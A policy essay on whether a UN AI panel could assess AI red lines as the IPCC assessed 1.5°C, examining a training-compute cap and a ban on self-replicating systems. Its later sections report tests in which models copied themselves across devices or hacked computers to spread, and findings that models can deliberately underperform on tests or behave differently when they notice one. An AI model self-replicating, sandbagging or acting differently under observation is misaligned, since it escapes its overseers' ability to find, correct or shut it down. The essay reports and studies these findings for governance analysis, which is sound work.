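The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Auditors could make it harder for a company to ignore its own thresholds. But these commitments cover how companies check their systems, not what the systems must never do.

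### Lines that people have asked governments to draw

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree on international red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. They left governments to choose the lines, although the organisers gave examples, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command and forbidding systems that replicate themselves. Governments have made no such agreement, with less than four weeks of 2026 left.

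Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, announced the call at the UN, and Bengio signed it. Less than six months later, the members of the UN AI panel elected them co-chairs. Joeri Rogelj's case shows that scientists with known opinions can write careful assessments, but he had not campaigned for the 1.5°C limit before he helped assess it. A government that disliked the panel's findings on a red line would bring up the co-chairs' support for the call.

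The newest proposal came on 30 November 2026, when the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a Prime Minister's Office statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. There is no agreed text yet, and the proposal does not commit any country, including Britain, to a particular limit.

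### How this compares with 1.5°C in 2015

No red line for AI has the broad agreement that 1.5°C had in December 2015. The nearest candidates each lack something that the climate limit had:

| Limit | Who has accepted it | Force | How exact it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5°C, in December 2015 | Nearly 200 states | Treaty aim of "pursuing efforts" | A temperature |
| EU bans in Article 5 | 27 states | Law, with fines | Named practices, some with exceptions |
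| UNESCO on social scoring and mass surveillance | 193 states | Recommendation | Key terms left open |
| Severe risks named in Seoul | 27 states and the EU | Declaration | Two capabilities, no thresholds |
| Company thresholds | 16 companies at first | Voluntary | Each company sets its own |
| Human control, in the Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Proposal | Undefined |

The 1.5°C limit was also weak in law, since countries promised only to try to stay within it. But nearly all of them had agreed to the same temperature, so the IPCC knew what to assess. The AI red lines that courts can enforce apply in only one region, and the one that almost every state has accepted is too vague to tell who has crossed it.

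Human control probably has the best chance of wide agreement. UN members have already promised in the Global Digital Compact to "ensure human oversight of technology", and ministers in Seoul worried about systems that evade it. Governments find it easy to support because none of them has had to say how much control is enough. They similarly promised in 1992 to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate without having to say how much interference was dangerous.

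## Whether an AI panel could assess a red line

The IPCC could compare 1.5°C with 2°C because several conditions held when it took on the task, or soon afterwards:

- Governments had named a limit.
- Temperature gave scientists a scale for measuring how close the world was to it.
- Researchers had studied how harm changes along that scale, and could quickly study it further.
- Modellers had tools for working out how the world could stay within the limit.
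- Nearly three years passed between the invitation and the report, so researchers had time to fill gaps.

No AI red line meets all of these conditions. Governments could set a limit by agreeing on precise wording in the General Assembly and asking the UN AI panel to assess it, but they can't meet the other conditions by voting.

Researchers have many scales for measuring AI. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, combines many test results into a single index. According to *Trends in AI*, the best models have gained about 14 points a year on this index since September 2024. A limit set at a particular score would be precise, but a higher score only means that a model does better on tests. Temperature doesn't measure harm either, but it works as a scale because researchers have spent decades finding out what happens to reefs, harvests and coasts as it rises.

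Similar research on AI has begun. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which people without scientific training planned a laboratory procedure with viruses. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who used only the internet. The study covered only planning, and several more steps lie between a feasible plan and an outbreak.

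Models of how to stay within a limit are even scarcer. The IPCC had 90 pathways for 1.5°C, but there is no comparable collection for any AI limit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants saw the appeal of an IPCC-like body that would compare risk models from independent teams, though those teams would first have to build the models.

AI researchers have the advantage that they can often repeat a test on the same model dozens of times in a week, whereas climate scientists cannot repeatedly warm the Earth by half a degree to measure the effects. But AI systems also change much faster than the climate does.

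How much these gaps matter depends on the line. The two below are illustrations.

### A cap on training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Suppose governments banned any training run above 10²⁸ operations. Existing rules set lower thresholds, and crossing them only triggers extra duties. For example, *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that under the EU AI Act, regulators presume a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

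The largest publicly known training run on Epoch AI's list is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5×10²⁶ operations. The compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, the largest run would now be around 5×10²⁷ operations, and a developer would reach the cap in about five months.

Developers can measure their own compute fairly easily from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, but outsiders mostly have to guess. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 public models at or above 10²⁵ operations, but rated only nine of the estimates as high-precision. For some models it inferred the compute from test scores, a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 when checked against known cases. It could not rule out that another 22 models had also reached the threshold.

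The link between compute and harm is a bigger problem. Like the carbon budget, a compute cap limits an input. Scientists are unsure how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes, but a tonne emitted in 2030 will cause about as much as one emitted in 1990. In contrast, developers get more capability from the same amount of compute every year as they improve their algorithms and data.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The table applies these rates to an ability that takes 10²⁸ operations today. The last column assumes Nvidia H100 chips that each perform 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of their maximum.

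| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after two years | Chips needed to do it in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10²⁸ | 800,000 |
| Twofold | 2.5×10²⁷ | 200,000 |
| Tenfold | 10²⁶ | 8,000 |
| Fiftyfold | 4×10²⁴ | 300 |

At the slowest rate, the cap would have to be cut to a quarter of its original level after two years to keep developers from reaching the same ability. At the fastest, they could reach it with less compute than the EU's threshold, on a few hundred chips that would be easy to hide.

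The estimates may be too high. They rest on few data points, and Epoch AI quotes a criticism that one estimate could be up to nine times too fast. Some of the gains also seem to depend on scale. In one experiment, a modern design was 6 times as efficient as an older one in small training runs, but 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If that holds generally, a cap on large runs would also limit the gains. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers also need compute to test new ideas, so restricting it may slow the progress that weakens the cap.

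Developers could also get around a cap without improving their training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways:

- letting a finished model work for longer on each problem
- training a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation
- fine-tuning a model for a new purpose, which usually takes less than 1% of the original compute

*Beyond Training* found that existing compute thresholds count training and ignore the compute used to run a model afterwards.

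Supporters of compute limits know most of this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls compute an indirect stand-in for risk and proposes that regulators revise the threshold quickly, using tests of what models can do. That is sensible, but it makes the cap very different from the 1.5°C limit, which scientists could spend three years assessing knowing it would not change. If regulators lower a cap every year, the panel would have to assess both the cap and the rule for lowering it.

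### A ban on releasing systems that can copy themselves

The other example is a ban on releasing any AI system that can copy itself to other people's computers without permission. This line is closer to the harm, because once copies are running in places their developer doesn't know about, nobody may be able to find them all and switch them off. But it is much harder to decide whether a system has crossed it.

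In March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reported that existing systems had already crossed the red line of self-replication. *RepliBench*, which introduced a set of tests the same year, concluded that five leading models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

The disagreement arises partly because the tests measure different things. The March paper examined whether a system could copy itself from start to finish. *RepliBench* breaks a broader task into parts, such as getting money and computers, obtaining the model's files, and keeping the copy running long-term. A copy that somebody deletes the next morning might count as a success in the March paper but fail the last of these parts in *RepliBench*.

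AI models have quickly improved at the separate tasks involved in copying themselves. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of *RepliBench*'s 20 groups of tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at getting money and computers than at installing a copy of a model and keeping it running.

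Such percentages are hard to turn into a yes or no. If copying takes four steps and a system succeeds at each 60% of the time, it completes all four in about 13% of attempts. If it can try twenty times, it has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming that the steps are independent and that nobody notices the failures and stops it. Governments would have to decide what chance of success, over how many attempts, was too high before the panel could tell them whether the system "can" copy itself.

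*AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) describes a more complete test, in which models broke into computers, copied themselves and used the copies to attack other computers. It was reportedly the first known demonstration of autonomous self-replication, although the March 2025 paper had made a similar claim fourteen months earlier. Which was first depends on whether copying counts when the system doesn't have to break into the new machine.

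The same question came up in October 2026, when the AI company Anthropic tested how models spread across a simulated network of eight devices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that only GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, completed every step, reaching all eight devices in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps, and Anthropic expected a smaller model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of the year.

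Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, replied that Anthropic had told the models to spread and left the devices without passwords. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed". He is right that it didn't show a model getting past ordinary security. But some real devices are badly protected too, so the result still matters to their owners.

The outcome therefore depends on the computers as well as the AI system, just as the outcome for the atoll depended on its sea wall too. If cloud companies check their customers' identities more carefully, an unchanged system that could rent a computer last year may fail to rent one now.

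A ban on release would also have to take effect before a model that crosses the line is released, because developers cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. With a temperature limit, the world can exceed it and perhaps return by removing carbon. If governments adopted Anthropic's test, at least one model that crosses the line would already be public.

### What governments would ask

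A request modelled on the Paris invitation could be as short as a sentence, and the panel would then have to turn it into questions. Five subjects would probably cover most of what governments need to know:

| Subject | Cap on training compute | Ban on releasing systems that can copy themselves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harms avoided | How much less likely would a catastrophe be with the cap, and for how many years? | How much damage could such systems do, and how much would the ban prevent if some are already public? |
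| Benefits forgone | Which advances in medicine, science and the economy need larger training runs? | Which useful tools need the same skills, such as agents that install software? |
| Ways to comply | Which research and training could continue under the cap? | Can developers remove the ability, or only train the system not to use it? |
| Ways to detect a breach | How large a training run could a state or company hide? | Which tests, against what security, show that a system has the ability? |
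| Who bears the costs | What would chip makers, leading developers and countries that started late each lose? | What would people who rely on free, downloadable models lose? |

The panel would be least able to answer the most important questions, which are about harm. Its September brief gave no probability for a severe loss of control, so the panel could hardly estimate how much a cap would reduce that probability. It could describe how a catastrophe might happen, which steps the cap would block and how strong the evidence is for each. That description would be useful, but no government could compare it with a sum of money.

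There is much more to work with on compliance and detection, at least for the cap. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes how governments could enforce one:

1. They ban training above the threshold.
2. They move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres.
3. They track new chips from the factory, so that only those data centres receive them.
4. Devices on the chips check that nobody is using them for banned training.
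5. Governments restrict research that would make the threshold useless.
6. Each country lets others verify that it is complying.

The panel could examine these steps one by one. Nearly all advanced AI chips come from a few factories, so new chips are fairly easy to track. Chips already sold are harder to find, especially if they were smuggled. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, but a hidden military training run would still breach the cap, so inspectors would also need access to military data centres.

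Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also shows how the drawbacks could spread. To enforce the research restrictions, governments might track AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work. If governments stopped trusting the monitoring devices, they might have to switch chips off and lose the benefits of legal models. A panel that counted only the lost training runs would badly understate the drawbacks.

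Barnett's plan lets people keep using existing models, so the companies that trained the largest ones before the ban would keep their lead. Countries with no such companies might see the ban the way China and India saw a strict carbon limit in Copenhagen, as a rule imposed after others had already taken what they needed.

Detection is the hardest part of the copying ban to assess. Testers could examine a system before release, but the UK AI Security Institute found that models can deliberately do badly on tests when told to. The institute searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs of models doing this unprompted and found none, though in a few cases a model noticed the test and behaved differently.

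After a model is released, the company that runs it often has the best evidence. When Anthropic looked for cases of its models reaching real systems during tests, it searched about 481 million records of their activity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Anthropic's own model, Claude, then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew of and no others as severe. No outside panel could do this without Anthropic's cooperation. When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, no company has the records.

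### What a report could add

Proposals for an "IPCC for AI" are older than the UN AI panel. Suleyman wrote in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* that politicians needed impartial and timely assessments to know what they were regulating and why. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) suggested design principles for such a body in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. Its seven authors, who included the heads of two AI companies and a former head of Google, wanted a general assessment of the evidence on AI safety. A report on a red line would be narrower.

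The panel might be better suited to a narrower task, assessing a red line that governments had already chosen. In its July report it told governments what needed regulating, and critics questioned why it had chosen the OpenAI incident for its first brief. If governments chose the line, the panel would have less reason to recommend one and wouldn't have to defend its choice of subject. It could report that a cap would delay certain systems by one to four years and cost a given amount, and leave governments to decide whether the delay was worth it.

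Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) argue in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* that keeping assessment separate from regulation protects scientists' credibility. Their main precedent is a UN scientific committee that has assessed the effects of radiation since 1955, while other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, have used its findings to set safety standards. The committee has kept its authority for nearly seventy years, but it started with the advantage that physicists could already measure a dose of radiation.

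A request could also direct research towards questions that companies have little reason to study. Industry pays for much AI research, and the Council on Foreign Relations argues that this funding favours commercial uses over effects on society. Few companies would pay to find out what the world would lose under a cap on their training runs, or whether a cheaper rule would work as well. The Paris invitation led modellers to produce results on 1.5°C that hardly anyone had wanted before. A request about copying could lead laboratories to run the same tests under the same conditions.

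*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) says that AI researchers have little practice at reaching a common position, and proposes that NeurIPS, one of their largest conferences, lead the effort to reach one. The proposal draws on the IPCC's history and doesn't require researchers to agree on everything. Researchers could still help a panel define "can copy itself" before anyone tests for it.

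### What could go wrong

The science may not be ready for a panel to assess a red line for AI. Velasco and colleagues write that there is no scientific consensus yet on what AI is or what effects it can have. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) consider AI's impacts harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more closely tied to national interests. This objection applies to the compute cap mostly on the question of harm. It is more serious for the copying ban, because researchers disagree about whether existing systems have already crossed that line.

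Evidence on AI also ages quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers research published before December 2025, so it could not include any of the copying studies of 2026. A panel working at the IPCC's pace would fall much further behind. If the compute needed for a given ability fell tenfold each year, it would fall by a factor of nearly 700 over the 34 months between the Paris invitation and the 1.5°C report. The analysis of how to verify a cap would stay current for longer, because data centres and chip factories take years to build.

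Companies hold much of the best evidence and don't publish it. Pouget and colleagues warn that a panel relying on peer-reviewed research would miss the latest results, while one relying on companies would have to worry about what they chose to share. The IPCC didn't have this problem when it assessed coral reefs, because no company owned them. By the Council on Foreign Relations' count, four of the UN AI panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. They may help the panel understand the evidence, but a finding that favoured their employers would look suspect.

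Participants in the risk-modelling workshop worried that companies and governments would push an AI panel towards low estimates of risk, as they thought governments had done with the IPCC. The 1.5°C report gives their view some support, because the world now looks likely to reach 1.5°C at or before the early end of the range of dates it gave, but that doesn't show that governments caused the error. Governments don't approve the UN AI panel's text, so commercial pressure is probably the greater danger for that panel.

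The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Ex Google CEO's Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence* makes nearly the opposite complaint. The institute, an American think tank that campaigns against regulation, predicts that an IPCC for AI would encourage groupthink and push sceptics aside, and calls the idea a "historic mistake". Groupthink is a risk for forty people who have to agree on a text. But an assessment can show disagreement, as the IPCC did when it published how many models had failed to find a pathway, and the panel could hardly avoid showing it on copying.

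The most serious danger is that the panel would give credibility to a badly placed line. A developer whose model took 9×10²⁷ operations to train could advertise that it was below the limit the UN had studied, even if better algorithms had made it more capable than any model the limit was meant to prevent. Negotiators once treated 2°C similarly, as a guardrail.

The EU uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training compute to decide which developers have extra duties, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* mentions the same figure as an example of an initial ceiling in proposals for regulation. Dozens of models had passed it by mid-2025. Epoch AI points out that any fixed threshold will cover more and more models, so regulators have to either oversee the growing number or raise the threshold. But to keep a given ability out of reach, they would need to lower it.

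The panel would pose the greatest risk to countries that can't check its work. Salvaggio warns that the panel's account of AI could become the only one available to states without their own researchers. The small island states faced a similar problem, but they had commissioned work from scientists in Potsdam and knew what they wanted before the IPCC began its report.

### Shorter briefs, or several lines at once

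Speed is the easiest of these problems to fix. The UN AI panel published its brief on the OpenAI incident about two months after the events ended. It could probably write one on self-copying about as quickly, explaining what each test measures and which results still hold. But the Council on Foreign Relations says that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. A few weeks would also be too short to work out what a global cap would cost, or who would pay.

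Pouget and colleagues proposed that the UN produce a broad report every few years, with governments closely involved, and that independent scientists publish a narrower one on advanced AI every year. For a red line, the UN report could cover definitions, costs and enforcement, and the annual one could update the test results and efficiency estimates. UNEP's yearly comparisons already supplement the IPCC's less frequent assessments in roughly this way.

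Comparing several lines would deal better with the danger of legitimising a bad one. Governments could ask about caps of 10²⁷, 10²⁸ and 10²⁹ operations, as well as no cap and a different kind of rule, such as making developers pay for any damage. The panel would then not be associated with any single number. Readers could also see how much extra time a tenfold stricter cap gave, which they couldn't learn from a report on one cap.

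For copying, the candidates would be different versions of the ban. It could cover systems that copy themselves:

- when someone tells them to, onto unprotected computers
- when someone tells them to, onto computers with ordinary security
- without anyone telling them to

Judging by Anthropic's test, at least one public model has reached the first version of the red line. The study that Min covered may bear on the second, depending on how well the researchers had protected the computers. As of late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had seen no evidence of spontaneous attempts, which are relevant to the third. Researchers who seem to contradict each other about the red line may have different versions in mind, and a panel could establish that in a short brief.

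Assessing more lines would take more work, and governments might refuse to pay for it. They might also prefer a narrow question, as they did in Bangkok when they limited the comparison to 1.5°C and 2°C. Whoever chose the candidate lines would still influence the result, because people tend to settle on the middle of whatever range they see.

None of this would get the panel better evidence from companies. The UK AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 leading systems, which shows that a public body can get access. But it publishes mainly combined results and keeps the details of its riskiest tests secret to prevent misuse. To get an answer about either line, governments would have to arrange for the panel to see such results in confidence, or require companies to run agreed tests and hand over the scores.
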